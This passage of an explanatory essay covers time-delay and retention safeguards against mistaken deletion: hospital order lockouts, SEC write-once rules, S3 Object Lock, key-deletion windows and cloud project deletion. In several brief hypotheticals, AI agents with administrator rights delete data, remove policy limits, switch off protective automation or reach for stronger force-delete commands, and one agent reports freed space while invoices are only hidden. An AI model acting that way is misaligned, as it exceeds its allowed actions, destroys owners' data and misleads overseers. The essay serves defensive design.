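Typing the initials did better than either, and it does more than slow the doctor down. If a doctor has the wrong record open but types the initials of the patient they have in mind, the screen stays blocked. The task exposes the mismatch, whereas a doctor can look at a name for 2.5 seconds without taking it in. Typing also takes a few seconds, so some of its benefit may come from the delay.

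Better information can reduce errors without delaying staff. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers more than 2.5 million orders for 71,851 patients. Wrong-patient orders were significantly less common when the record displayed the patient's photograph. But an extra step can be useless if nothing makes people pay attention to it. Gould and colleagues cite an earlier number-entry experiment by Wiseman and colleagues, in which a separate checking stage with no lockout did not reduce errors.

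A pause can make people check. The laboratory experiment is the best evidence for this because its groups differed only in how long they had to wait. In hospitals, the case for the pause itself is weaker than the case for showing staff whose record they have open or making them type in the patient's identity.

### From seconds to days

In all these studies, the person who waited had made the request, was at the screen, and had the necessary facts in front of them. But when a cloud resource is pending deletion, a program may have sent the request, the person responsible may be asleep, and the evidence that the deletion is a mistake may be in another department's files.

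The theory of lockouts also predicts that the mechanism will disappear over such periods. A week is about 200,000 times as long as the three-second lockout that worked well on the students, and by the inequality above, everyone would switch to something else almost at once. A designer therefore can't use the rise from 34% to 62% to predict the effect of a seven-day delay.

Second thoughts do carry over to deletion windows, at least those that come quickly. Adelman and colleagues estimated that staff at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009, based on orders that the staff themselves cancelled within ten minutes without being prompted by an alert. A deletion window of an hour or 30 days would give an engineer the same opportunity. The measure covers only the first ten minutes, so it doesn't show how many more errors people would notice on the second day or the twentieth.

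After the first few minutes, catching a mistake is more likely to require a new fact or another person. The bell at South Croydon would have given Hillier a new fact if he had still been waiting when it rang. Crowe was another person, but his telephone call failed because the question was too vague to expose the mistake. A message asking a colleague "Is this deletion OK?" has the same weakness. A message that names the database, lists the programs that used it that week and shows who asked for its removal gives the colleague something to recognise, as the photograph does for a doctor.

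Asking the requester to type the resource's name is less promising when the requester is a program. Typing helps a doctor catch a mistake because the doctor may be thinking of a different patient from the one on the screen. A program that has picked the wrong database will usually enter that database's name and pass the check.

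## Since the 1990s: retention locks on stored records

A retention lock works without anyone having to pause or check. Until it expires, it blocks careless and malicious requests alike. Cloud companies now sell these locks as protection against ransomware and accidents. They also advertise them as suitable for complying with an American rule about stockbrokers' records, and much of the idea comes from that rule.

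### From burned disks to expiry dates

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, requires brokers to keep order tickets, ledgers, trade confirmations and business correspondence, in many cases for three years. Its examiners use these records to check whether a broker has obeyed the law, so a broker who has broken it has a reason to alter them. Under Rule 17a-4, brokers could store the records on microfilm from 1970, and in June 1993 the SEC's staff allowed optical disks too, provided nobody could rewrite or erase them. On the disks the SEC described, a laser burned a pattern into a metallic film. This kind of storage is called write-once storage, or WORM, for "write once, read many".

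In 1997 the SEC put this permission into the rule itself and widened it to any electronic medium that was "non-rewriteable, non-erasable". The change made little difference at first because, as KMWorld's *SEC rule changes* pointed out, the condition still effectively limited brokers to optical disks.

A burned disk never becomes easier to alter, so it is not a time-delay interlock. The three-year limit existed only in the rule until the SEC's *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003) accepted a new kind of system that manufacturers had begun selling. These systems used ordinary magnetic disks, with built-in software that stored an expiry date with each record and blocked any change until then. The SEC accepted them as long as nobody could turn the software off. It reasoned that a record only had to be indelible for as long as the broker had to keep it.

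The SEC did not accept systems that relied on passwords or approval policies, since these only reduced the risk that someone would erase a record. It also did not accept a "finger print", a code calculated from a record's contents, because this can reveal a change to the record but does not prevent the loss of the original.

According to the law firm Davis Polk (2022), brokers had long seen little benefit in write-once records. Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022) explains that many ran their businesses on constantly updated systems, which fit badly with storage that never changes. In 2022 the SEC offered an alternative (*Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*). Since 3 January 2023, brokers have been able to keep an audit trail instead, from which they can re-create any original record that someone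 alters or erases.

An audit trail is a weaker safeguard against mistakes than a write-once record, because the mistaken change goes through and somebody has to notice and reverse it. The trail also has to be stored where the same mistake can't affect it.

### How Amazon S3 Object Lock works

In S3, AWS's storage service, customers keep files, which AWS calls objects, in containers called buckets. Object Lock works only in a bucket with versioning, which keeps the old copy of a file when someone uploads a new one under the same name. Once a customer enables Object Lock on a bucket, nobody can disable it or suspend versioning there.

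Each version of a file has its own retain-until date. The customer can choose the date directly or give the bucket a default retention period. In an example from AWS, a file is 15 days into a 30-day retention period when someone uploads a replacement with a 60-day period. The old version can be deleted 15 days after the upload and the new one 60 days after it. Anyone with permission to set retention periods can lengthen one, but the mode determines whether anyone can shorten it.

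In compliance mode, the only way to delete a locked version early is to close the entire AWS account. The weaker governance mode lets users with the override permission delete the file, or shorten or remove its lock. That makes it closer to the access controls that the SEC rejected in 2003, but it is useful for testing a retention period before making it permanent.

A customer can also place a legal hold on a file, for example during a lawsuit. The hold lasts until someone with the right permission removes it. If the retention period has expired by then, the file can be deleted immediately.

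If a request to delete a locked file names a particular version, S3 returns an error. If the request gives only the file's name, S3 reports success and adds a delete marker, which hides the file from ordinary programs but leaves the locked version in place. In *S3 object lock in compliance mode*, a thread on AWS's support forum, a user who had expected an error called this behaviour "counter intuitive".

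Google and Microsoft offer similar locks. Google's Bucket Lock sets a minimum age for deleting anything in a bucket, and once the customer locks that policy, nobody can shorten or remove it. Azure, Microsoft's cloud, has immutability policies that can be locked, and its backup vaults have a comparable setting. Microsoft says that choosing "Locked" for a vault puts the storage itself into a write-once state. In all three services, an administrator can still remove a retention policy that nobody has locked.

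### Protection without a watcher

Catching a mistake in a deletion window depends on five conditions, and the dental clinic with the old X-rays could fail any of them. If the clinic had locked those images in compliance mode, nobody would have had to notice the request, recognise the mistake or have the power to cancel. The only two remaining conditions would be that the lock covers the images and that the locked copies contain everything that matters. With the same invented odds of nine in ten for each condition, the clinic keeps its images 81% of the time with the lock, compared with 59% with the deletion window.

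Britain's National Cyber Security Centre makes a similar comparison in *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*. It says a service that blocks all deletion leaves an attacker no way to destroy a backup, while soft delete fails if the owner doesn't notice the deletion before the recovery period ends. It adds that delayed deletion works only if the service also sends an alert that reaches the owner even when the attacker controls the owner's systems.

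Because the clock starts when a file is stored, an agent told to cut storage costs may well begin with old files whose locks have expired. Retention locks suit backups better, because new backups are made regularly. A company that makes a backup every night and locks it for 30 days always has about 30 locked copies.

Even then, somebody has to notice if the data going into the backups is wrong. Suppose an agent corrupts a customer database on 1 March. Every backup from that night onwards contains the corruption. The last good copy dates from 28 February and stays locked until 30 March, after which a routine clean-up may delete it, so the company has four weeks to discover the problem. The NCSC recommends keeping backups for a fixed time rather than keeping a fixed number, so that a burst of bad copies can't replace the good ones. If a company kept only the latest 30, a faulty agent that made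 a backup every minute would replace them all in half an hour.

AWS addressed the problem of old files in September 2026 with event holds, which start the countdown when somebody releases the hold (*Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds*, 2026). AWS's *Flexibly control Amazon S3 Object Lock retention based on real business events* gives the example of a 30-day countdown as a defence against ransomware. In compliance mode nobody can shorten the countdown, so a ten-year-old file gets the same 30 days as one from last week. AWS suggests letting one login release holds and another delete files, which would prevent an agent with a single login from doing both.

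During the countdown, anyone with the right permission can extend the date or put a new hold on the file. This is much like cancelling a pending deletion, and it also depends on someone noticing. The main difference is that when the countdown ends, the file only becomes deletable. It stays until a person or an automatic clean-up rule deletes it.

### An agent in a locked bucket

Suppose a company keeps invoices, encrypted with its own key, in an S3 bucket under a seven-year compliance lock. An AI agent with administrator permissions is asked to tidy up.

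The agent first deletes 40,000 invoices by name. S3 returns a success response for each one, and the accounting software can no longer find them. The company can restore the invoices by removing the delete markers, which are not locked. But the agent has good reason to report that it has freed the space, and if nobody opens the old invoices, the markers may stay in place. When the locks expire, a clean-up rule can permanently delete the hidden versions. The retention lock has then worked as an ordinary deletion window, perhaps several years long.

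Next, the agent mistakenly changes the tax rate on some invoices and uploads them again. The originals remain locked as earlier versions, so the company can restore them, but until it does, any program that requests one of these invoices by name gets the incorrect version. The bucket's default retention period also applies to the new versions, so the company must store the incorrect invoices for seven years.

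The agent can't shorten the lock on an existing invoice, but it might change the bucket's default so that new invoices arrive with a shorter lock or none. A program can also override the default by specifying its own lock settings when it uploads a file. AWS warns that the default "is not an enforcement control" and recommends a separate policy, set above the level of the individual account, that rejects uploads with the wrong settings. Lengthening a lock is easier than shortening one. If the agent types 70 years when it meant 7, S3 accepts the change, since the maximum is 100 years, and nobody can undo it.

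The agent's most damaging mistake would be to have the encryption key destroyed, which would leave every invoice in the bucket intact but unreadable. AWS's *Object Lock considerations* warns that the lock does not protect against the loss of a key. AWS makes customers wait before it destroys a key, but that wait is a separate safeguard and much shorter than the lock's retention period. Once the key is gone, the company keeps paying to store unreadable files that it isn't allowed to delete. The NCSC lists keys as a weak point of backups for the same reason and suggests, among other measures, printing a master key on paper and putting it in a safe.

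### What a lock costs

Setting a compliance lock is itself irreversible, and the lock takes effect with no waiting period. Suppose a company pays $200 a month to store some files. If someone locks them for ten years instead of one, the extra nine years cost $21,600. The cloud consultancy DoiT describes how an attacker could do this on purpose, by creating a bucket with a long compliance lock and filling it with enormous files, which would cost the victim thousands or tens of thousands of dollars a month. The victim could stop the charges only by closing the account and losing everything else in it.

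AWS's remedies all must be set up in advance. Customers can try out a period in governance mode, or set a policy that rejects periods above a maximum, which is ten days in AWS's example. For a legal dispute of uncertain length, AWS recommends a legal hold, since the customer can remove it when the dispute ends. Event holds can remove the need to guess a date, but they can also extend retention past the maximum, because S3 checks the limit when a request arrives and the date then moves forward while the hold is on. A customer who wants a firm limit also has to restrict who can use holds.

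Locked storage is expensive even when the retention date is set correctly, because the bill grows with the amount of data. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Immutable Backups* (2026) lists write-once magnetic tape, which can last thirty years or more, as the cheapest option per terabyte. The tape drive prevents overwriting, and no remote attacker or agent can reach a cartridge on a shelf. People can still lose, mislabel or damage the cartridge, and restoring a full system from tape can take days.

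The hardest problem to avoid is legal. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, and a lock that nobody can open blocks lawful deletions along with mistaken ones. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, gives a partial answer in its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). An organisation can refuse to erase data that EU or national law obliges it to keep. A French company is therefore fairly safe in locking invoices that French tax law requires it to keep. The exception wouldn't cover a company that locked the same data only because of an American rule such as 17a-4, though another exception might, such as the need to defend a legal claim.

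The rules for backups are less settled. In 2025, 32 authorities examined how 764 organisations handle erasure and found inconsistent practices for deleting personal data from backups. The law requires erasure "without undue delay", and the EDPB says it may issue guidance on what this means for backups. For now, a short lock is easier to defend, since a 30-day lock delays erasure by at most 30 days. A company could also encrypt each person's data under a separate key and destroy that key on request, making the data unreadable. The encrypted data would still exist, so this method depends on regulators treating unreadable data as erased.

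### Attacks and accidents in 2025 and 2026

Attackers routinely target the copies a victim would use to recover. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, covers this in *Inhibit System Recovery* (2019, last updated May 2026), which lists deleting snapshots and backups and switching off versioning. One of its examples is a series of attacks on Poland in 2025 with wipers, programs that destroy data. The attackers deleted the recovery copies that Windows makes of its own disks, which takes a single command. Ordinary copies like these offer little protection against someone with administrator privileges.

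The same is true if the administrator's powers belong to an agent. *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026), from the data company Snowflake, argues that an agent needs broad permissions to be useful, so backups under the same permissions are a poor last resort. Snowflake has an interest in this conclusion because it sells write-once backups, but the argument is sound, and agents have deleted production data, as at the software company PocketOS. Evidence of a retention lock stopping an agent is much harder to find, partly because when a lock works, the agent gets an error message and nobody writes an incident report.

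The best recent test of these locks is an attack described in Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025), in which a gang broke into a large company's Azure systems. The gang took over a program's account that had the highest administrative role and no second login step. It copied the company's data to its own servers, then began deleting the originals and their backups.

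Some of the deletions failed because the company had protected part of its storage with immutability policies and part with resource locks, a simpler Azure setting that blocks deletion until an administrator removes it. The attackers now had an administrator's powers, so they removed many of these protections and carried on deleting. The immutability policies they removed were presumably unlocked, since Azure doesn't let anyone delete a locked one. Data under the remaining policies survived. Microsoft has an interest in showing that its storage works, but this account is unflattering, and it supports the distinction the SEC drew in 2003 between a lock that someone can turn off and one that nobody can.

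The retention policies didn't protect the stolen copies, and the gang contacted its victims over Microsoft Teams to demand a ransom. It also tried to get around the policies it couldn't remove by creating a new encryption key, encrypting the surviving data with it, and deleting the key. On AWS the encryption would have failed, because nobody can change the encryption of a file while Object Lock protects it. On Azure the data's safety depended on a different delay, the 90 days for which Azure keeps a deleted key recoverable by default. A victim who notices in time can restore the key and read the data again.

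## Since the mid-2010s: waiting periods before encryption keys are destroyed

Destroying an encryption key has the same effect as destroying everything encrypted under it. The gang that attacked Azure storage relied on this when it encrypted the data it couldn't delete and then deleted the key. An employee or an agent can accidentally destroy data this way while deleting keys that look unused.

One key often protects a lot of data. As AWS explains, each encrypted disk has its own data key, which AWS encrypts under a main key that the customer chooses. A company with 500 disks may depend on a single main key, typically 32 bytes long. Deleting that key takes one request and makes the disks unreadable, along with any backups encrypted under it, whereas deleting the disks one by one would take 500 requests and might leave the backups intact.

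Customers also can't easily tell beforehand how much data deleting a key would make unreadable, because AWS doesn't record how much they have encrypted under it. Keeping a copy of the key may not help either. AWS ties data encrypted under a symmetric key, which uses the same secret to encrypt and decrypt, to metadata specific to that key. AWS warns that a customer who deletes such a key and loads identical key material into a new one still can't read the old data.

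### From request to deletion on AWS

At first, customers of AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) could disable keys but not delete them. AWS (2015) introduced deletion on 15 October 2015, with a waiting period of 7 to 30 days in which customers could check whether they still needed the key. In the launch blog post, AWS also announced that disabled keys, until then free, would cost $1 a month each from April 2016, and that customers could avoid the charge by deleting them. This gave customers a small reason to delete old keys, even though leaving them disabled was safer.

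According to AWS's *Schedule key deletion*, an engineer who selects one or more keys on the AWS website today gets a warning that includes how many of them were used recently, and a table showing when each was last used. The engineer then enters a waiting period and ticks a box to confirm that the keys will stop working immediately.

A program skips these screens. According to AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion*, the program's request needs only the key's identifier, and AWS waits 30 days if the request doesn't specify a number. The sample request on the same page specifies 7 days, the minimum, and the command-line example in the instructions for engineers specifies 10. An agent that copies either example gets a much shorter window than one that leaves the number out.

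Once AWS accepts the request, the key is pending deletion and AWS will not encrypt or decrypt anything with it. AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, records who made the request, what waiting period they chose and when the key will be deleted.

Until then, anyone with the right permission can cancel the deletion. According to AWS's *Cancel key deletion*, the key comes back disabled, so someone has to enable it before the programs that depend on it work again. If nobody cancels, AWS deletes the key and its metadata and writes a second log entry. In the example AWS published in 2015, this entry lists AWS as the actor, so an investigator has to check the first entry to find out who requested the deletion.

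Keys with copies in several regions take longer to delete. AWS won't delete the primary key while any replica exists, and the primary's waiting period begins only when the last replica is deleted. A primary scheduled for deletion can't encrypt or decrypt while it still has replicas, and this may last indefinitely.

A customer can set a minimum for the waiting period that callers choose. In an example from AWS, a policy rejects any request with a waiting period of 21 days or less, which makes 22 days the minimum. The limit works only if it is in a policy the caller can't edit. The sample policy for key administrators in AWS's *Control access to key deletion* also lets them rewrite the key's policy, so an agent with that role could remove a limit set there and try again.

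The same sample policy lets administrators both schedule deletions and cancel them. An administrator who regrets a request can therefore reverse it, but an attacker who takes over an administrator's login can interfere with attempts to save the key. AWS still allows changes to a key's policy while the key is pending deletion, and the policy helps determine who may cancel.

### Loss of use as an alarm

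Because AWS disables the key immediately, a mistaken deletion often begins as an outage. *Key state behavior*, from the business-process automation company Camunda, describes an example. If a customer disables the key that protects a Camunda installation, the installation freezes and can't read or write anything until the customer enables the key again. An installation also can't start while its key is scheduled for deletion. Microsoft says that an Azure database becomes inaccessible when its server loses access to the key.

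When a payroll system freezes, someone is likely to complain within hours, even without having looked at a list of pending deletions. The complaint is also better evidence of a mistake than the list, which may show the key only as a long string of letters and numbers. Losing the use of a key can therefore meet two of the conditions for catching a mistake: someone notices the pending deletion and recognises that it is wrong.

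Other failures may go unnoticed, as when a program that runs overnight fails, records an error that nobody reads and tries again the next night. AWS's *Create an alarm that detects use of a KMS key pending deletion* explains how a customer can set up an alert for these cases. A filter searches the activity log for the error that AWS returns when someone tries to use a key that is pending deletion, and a single match triggers an email.

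The customer has to set this up in advance. The email reports that an alarm has changed from "OK" to "Alarm" but doesn't name the key or the operation, so the recipient must search the log for both. Crowe's question to Howes at Welwyn Garden City had the same defect because it didn't specify the train.

Customers can also set up a warning about the deletion request itself. The cloud consultancy tecRacer's *Creating an Alarm to Detect Usage of a Pending Deletion KMS Keys* (2024) shows how to do this by changing the filter. It also extends the original alarm to passwords and other secrets that are pending deletion. AWS describes a similar email notice, sent whenever a key becomes disabled or pending deletion.

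The two kinds of alert complement each other. A notice about the deletion request arrives even if no program needs the key that month, but it also arrives for every intended deletion, so a team that retires 200 keys may stop reading the 200 notices. An alert about attempted use is rarer and more informative because it arrives only when something still depends on the key.

The response to a scheduled deletion can be fully automated. In a design published by AWS, a rule detects each scheduled deletion, sends an alert and starts a program that cancels it, whether or not it was a mistake. Staff who want to destroy a key would presumably have to switch the program off first, and an agent with enough permissions could do that too.

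### Where the alarm stays silent

The alarm can come too late for a running server with an encrypted disk, because the server needs its main key again only when someone reattaches the disk. Other AWS services handle data keys differently, so a customer can't assume that all of them will fail promptly.

A newer safeguard is meant to block such deletions before the waiting period begins. In April 2026, AWS (2026) started showing customers when each key was last used and introduced a policy condition based on that date. Under AWS's example rule, nobody can delete or disable a key used within the past 365 days. AWS refuses an agent's request to delete such a key, even if no person notices the attempt.

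AWS began tracking key use on 23 April 2026 in most regions, and it counts the days from then for an older key with no recorded use. A customer who adopts the 365-day rule in those regions therefore can't delete any key until late April 2027, however long it has been idle. After that, the rule will permit the deletion of a key even if a disk it encrypts has been running continuously for more than a year, because AWS records no use of the key during that time. AWS tells customers to check for such disks and their saved copies regardless of the date of last use.

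Public keys create a different problem. An asymmetric key has two halves, a public one that anyone can use to encrypt and a private one that decrypts. Suppose an insurer's app uses the public half to encrypt medical documents before customers send them in. If someone schedules the key for deletion, AWS disables the private half but can't control copies of the public half, so the app keeps encrypting documents without any error.

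If the insurer opens the documents every day, it will notice the problem when they fail to decrypt, but if it stores them unopened in case of a dispute, nobody may find out until the private key is gone. The loss also grows after the deletion, because the app keeps producing documents that nobody can ever read. AWS warns that its alarm can't detect this use of the public key, and advises customers to check the log for signs that someone has downloaded the key.

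The simplest gap is data that nobody reads during the waiting period. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* mentions a process that runs once a quarter. If someone schedules its key for deletion at a random point in the quarter, a 30-day window will include the next run only about one time in three. Disaster backups are even less likely to be read during the window, because their owner may never need them.

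AWS and Google both recommend disabling a key before scheduling its deletion. A disabled key causes the same errors as one pending deletion but has no deadline, so the owner of a quarterly process can wait until the process has run successfully. Google adds that even a careful series of checks can't guarantee that nobody needs the key.

### Google's and Microsoft's versions

On AWS, the person or program requesting the deletion chooses the waiting period, whereas on Google Cloud it is set when the key is created. According to Google Cloud's *Key version states*, the period can be between 24 hours and 120 days, defaults to 30 days, and can't be changed for that key afterwards. This prevents an agent that mistakenly deletes a key from shortening the wait, but it also prevents a team from lengthening a period that was set too short. A team that copies a test configuration with a 24-hour period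 into its live system has to replace the key and re-encrypt the data to get a longer one.

An organisation can reduce this risk by setting a minimum waiting period for all new keys. Google Cloud's *Control key version destruction* lists options of 7, 15, 30, 60, 90 and 120 days. It also describes an optional rule that a key must be disabled before its destruction can be scheduled. This rule alone wouldn't slow an agent much, since the agent could disable the key and schedule its destruction a moment later. Google suggests giving the two permissions to different users, so that destroying a key requires two people, or a person and an agent.

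On its website, Google also makes users type the key's name before they can schedule the key for destruction. Like typing a patient's initials, this step is more likely to help a person than an agent.

Azure stores keys, passwords and certificates in containers called key vaults. When someone deletes a vault or an item in it, Azure soft-deletes it, keeping it recoverable for 7 to 90 days before purging it automatically. The vault's creator sets the period, which is 90 days by default, and nobody can change it later.

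A user with the purge permission can skip the 90-day wait by running a second command that destroys the item immediately. Microsoft generally limits the purging of whole vaults to the subscription's owner and users with a special role. For individual items, Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault soft delete overview* explains that, under Azure's older permission system, nobody, including owners, has the purge permission until someone grants it.

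A setting called purge protection makes the wait compulsory. Once a customer turns it on, nobody can turn it off or purge anything early, and Microsoft says this applies to Microsoft too. This resembles S3's compliance mode, except that the waiting period starts at deletion, so an old key gets the same protection as a new one. Purge protection is off by default, although most Azure services that work with Key Vault require it.

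| | AWS | Google | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the window | The caller, in each request: 7 to 30 days, default 30 | The key's creator: 24 hours to 120 days, default 30 days | The vault's creator: 7 to 90 days, default 90 |
| Who can shorten it | The caller, to 7 days, unless a policy sets a higher minimum | Nobody, once the key exists | Anyone with the purge permission can end it at once; nobody can if purge protection is on |
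| Who can cancel | Anyone with the cancel permission, including full administrators | Anyone with the restore permission, such as a key administrator | Anyone with the recover permission |
| What stops working meanwhile | Encryption and decryption with the key; some disks keep running | Encryption and decryption with the key | Everything except listing, recovering and purging |

Cancelling a deletion doesn't always restore everything. Google, like AWS, returns the key in a disabled state. Azure's process can cause more trouble. When someone deletes a whole vault, Azure also deletes the records of which users and programs have roles in it, and recovering the vault doesn't restore them. An administrator has to recreate these records, and until then programs that relied on those roles may be unable to reach their keys.

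### How the defaults became stricter

AWS has kept the same range and the same 30-day default since 2015. Google started with a default of 24 hours and kept it until early 2024. Under that default, a key scheduled for deletion at six on a Friday evening was gone by six on Saturday evening, and a company that worked ordinary office hours would have discovered the loss on Monday.

According to the *Cloud KMS release notes*, Google let customers choose the length of the window in August 2021 and added the two rules for whole organisations in November 2023. On 1 February 2024, it raised the default for new keys to 30 days. Owners of existing keys with the old default had until 1 May to opt out, after which Google moved the remaining keys to 30 days. The notes, which run to August 2026, list no later change to the window. Comments in some of Google's sample code still give 24 hours as the time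 limit for restoring a key.

How Google made the change probably mattered as much as the length of the new window. From 2021, anyone worried about a 24-hour window could have chosen a longer one for new keys. The people most at risk had never thought about the setting, and the new default protected them too because it applied automatically to their existing keys.

Microsoft took longer to make its safeguard compulsory. It added soft delete to Key Vault as an option in 2016. *Breaking Change*, a post by Valon_Kolica (2020) on Microsoft's community forum, announced that the company would turn it on for every vault by the end of that year. Microsoft missed that date, and a later version of its *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection* said that customers would lose the ability to opt out in February 2025. Security guidance reproduced in Tenable's *8.3.5 Ensure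 'Purge protection' is set to 'Enabled'* confirms that Microsoft enabled soft delete on all vaults that month.

Microsoft still warns in its instructions that deletion is permanent in a vault without soft delete, and explains how to check for it. The warning may be left over from before 2025, but the check is quick. Customers have more reason to check purge protection, which is off by default in new vaults.

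### Settings that skip the wait

Compulsory soft delete seems to have been difficult because a deleted item keeps its name until Azure purges it, and vault names must be unique across all of Azure. Many teams use scripts that delete a test system and rebuild it under the same names. With soft delete on, the rebuild fails because the old names are still taken. According to the 2020 announcement, customers' automation might break unless it purged the old items first.

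The obvious fix is to add a purge command after each delete command, which gets the script working again but removes the waiting period for everything it deletes. This is harmless in a test system that holds no real data. But if an engineer or an agent later runs the same script against a live vault, using a login that may purge, it permanently destroys the keys in quick succession. The waiting period is on by default throughout, but the script bypasses it with a documented command intended for that purpose.

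Purge protection would block the second command, but it would also make the test team wait up to 90 days to reuse a name or invent a new one for every rebuild. Google avoids most of this conflict because purging a key sooner wouldn't free its name. Customers have been able to remove old keys from their lists since March 2026, but they can never reuse the names.

Customers can also skip the waiting period for keys that they create elsewhere and load into the cloud. AWS (2016) introduced these imported keys and let customers delete the key material on demand. The key then stops working until the customer loads the same material again, so immediate deletion is reasonable if the customer has kept a copy. If the original is lost, deletion is irreversible, and AWS cannot know this when it carries out the request. Google also allows a waiting period of zero for keys that can only be imported.

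A waiting period in one service can't protect a key that someone destroys in another. Some companies keep their main keys in a separate system connected to AWS. According to AWS, if an agent deletes a key in that system, the corresponding key in AWS becomes unusable. AWS starts no countdown because it never received a deletion request. Deleting the entire cloud project or account that contains a key can also destroy the key, under different rules.

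Providers have other reasons to allow short waits. Google recommends lower minimums for development and testing, where an unwanted deletion does less harm. Some customers also destroy keys on purpose to make personal data unreadable, and a long window delays that erasure. Cost is a weaker reason. AWS lists it among the motives for deleting keys, but at the 2015 price of $1 a month, keeping a disabled key for a year would cost $12. That is a small expense for a key that might protect 500 disks, and the owner can still delete it later.

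## Deletion windows for cloud projects and accounts, and two failures in 2022 and 2024

On Google Cloud, a project holds everything that belongs to one piece of work, such as an online shop's servers, databases, pictures and encryption keys. A customer can run a whole business in one project or create one for each team. Google Cloud treats deleting a project as a request to delete everything in it, so one mistaken command can do far more damage than losing one key.

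### How Google shuts down a project

When someone shuts down a project, Google's systems look up the project's number and broadcast a suspension signal to every service with resources in it. Servers stop, for example, and database tables enter a recovery period. According to Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects*, the project becomes unusable immediately. Google disconnects it from the customer's billing account and emails the user who made the request and any technical contacts the customer has registered.

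For the next 30 days, the project's owners can restore it. Google then sends the services another signal to start deleting, and repeats it until they have all acknowledged it. Removing the data from Google's working systems generally takes about two months from the request, and old backups can hold copies for up to six months. The customer can't use any of those copies, so they can't reverse the deletion after 30 days.

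A restored project doesn't start working straight away. An owner has to reconnect the billing account by hand, some services need up to 36 hours to recover, and the credentials that let an app's users sign in can take up to three days. An online shop could lose a weekend's sales even if it cancels the shutdown within an hour.

Customers can also block deletion with a lien. According to Google Cloud's *Protect projects with liens*, nobody can delete a project with a lien until someone removes the lien. Google adds some liens itself, for instance on projects that contain Oracle databases. A lien imposes no waiting period, so it isn't a time-delay interlock, and its protection depends on who can remove it. Google Cloud's *Protect project liens by using Privileged Access Manager* warns that a project's owner can remove the lien and then delete the project. An agent using the owner's login could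 do the same with two commands. Google's remedy is to require another person's approval before anyone can remove a lien.

Even a lien that the agent can remove may help. The agent's first attempt to delete the project fails, and anyone who lists the project's liens can see the reason recorded by whoever placed the lien. A reason such as "Holds the only copy of the 2019 survey" would give a careful agent, or the person supervising it, grounds to stop.

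### Shorter deadlines inside the 30 days

Google warns that some services delete their data much sooner than 30 days after a project is shut down. Pub/Sub, which passes messages between programs, is one of them. Another is Cloud Storage, which stores files and may delete them after seven days. A project that can't work without those files may therefore have only seven days in which it can be usefully restored.

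In a post on Google's developer forum, *Cloud storage bucket recovery after deleting a project*, a user named Arine described deleting a project that the team thought it no longer used. About two weeks later, the team discovered that the project's storage had been supplying many of its pictures. Arine restored the project and reconnected billing, which brought back some resources but not the storage bucket.

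This is a single forum account, so it doesn't establish how often buckets disappear this way, but it is consistent with Google's warning. The case met four of the five conditions for a catch: the window applied, somebody noticed the missing pictures and understood why they were missing, and Arine had the power to cancel. The fifth condition failed because cancelling no longer restored everything that mattered.

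Customers can also lose the 30-day recovery period when they try to stop charges or keep a project ID. Google Cloud's *Shut down and restore a project with Oracle resources* says that billing for Oracle databases continues during the recovery period. Customers can stop the charges immediately by deleting the databases before the project, but then nobody can recover the databases. Google never lets anyone reuse the ID of a deleted project, so it advises customers who want to keep an ID to delete the project's contents and leave the project in place. The project's 30-day window then never starts, and the contents have only the protection that each service offers.

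### AWS accounts and GitLab projects

AWS keeps a closed account for 90 days before permanently closing it and deleting its contents. GitLab, a service where programmers store and work on code, keeps deleted projects for 30 days on GitLab.com. Organisations that run GitLab on their own servers can choose how long to keep them.

| | Window | Who can undo the deletion | Who can force it through early |
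|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud project | 30 days | The project's owners | Google describes no way to do this for a whole project |
| AWS account | 90 days | AWS Support, if the customer asks | AWS describes no way to do this |
| GitLab.com project | 30 days | The customer | Administrators of the site |
| Self-managed GitLab project | 1 to 90 days | The customer | By default, users who can delete the project; administrators always |

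AWS also sets shorter deadlines within its 90 days. To reopen an account, the customer must contact AWS Support and pay any outstanding balance within 30 days of the closure, according to AWS. If someone closes an account on 15 January, the bill for that month arrives at the beginning of February and is due by 14 February. The customer may lose domain names registered through the account sooner than the rest of it. AWS sends daily emails for up to five days and then suspends the domain. Depending on the registrar, AWS then either deletes the domain within 30 days or hands it back.

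An AI agent would find it hard to close a standalone AWS account by accident, because AWS accepts the request only through its website and only from the root user. Accounts that belong to a larger organisation have less protection, since a program can close them through the API. But AWS lets an organisation close only 10% of these accounts in any 30 days, with a minimum limit of 10 accounts and a maximum of 1,000. If a faulty agent tried to close all 300 of a company's accounts, it would close 30 before AWS refused the rest. The limit applies even if nobody is monitoring the agent, although a company with only eight accounts could lose them all.

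S3's compliance locks don't outlast the account either, so closing it can turn a seven-year lock into a 90-day window.

GitLab used to delete projects immediately unless an administrator or group owner had turned on protection. From 22 May 2023, it made a delay the default for paying customers, fixed at seven days on GitLab.com (GitLab, 2023). It then extended the delay to free users, and on 10 July 2025 raised it to 30 days on GitLab.com (GitLab, 2025). GitLab's plan for the longer window, *Extend pending deletion period from 7 to 30 days on SaaS*, mentioned mistakes "discovered weeks later" and predicted fewer support requests about irreversible deletions.

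Others thought seven days was far too long. One complaint in GitLab's *Project soft delete should only occur if soft delete is enabled* was "Removing a fork should not take one week" (a fork is a copy of someone else's project). The delay also caused timeouts in Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a written configuration, because it waited for the project to disappear. A GitLab user suggested a "force_delete" option for such cases. An AI agent that hits the same timeout might conclude that the deletion has failed and look for a stronger command.

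GitLab's draft release notes, *Delayed deletion of projects by default, to avoid catastrophes*, explain that the delay had been off by default on GitLab.com because nobody could delete a project immediately when necessary. GitLab therefore planned to add immediate deletion and then turn on the delay. By October 2025, it had decided not to let users skip the wait on GitLab.com. GitLab's *Support disabled deletion section in group/project settings* describes a new setting that controls whether users can skip it. The setting is off on GitLab.com but on by default for self-managed installations, and administrators can skip the wait regardless.

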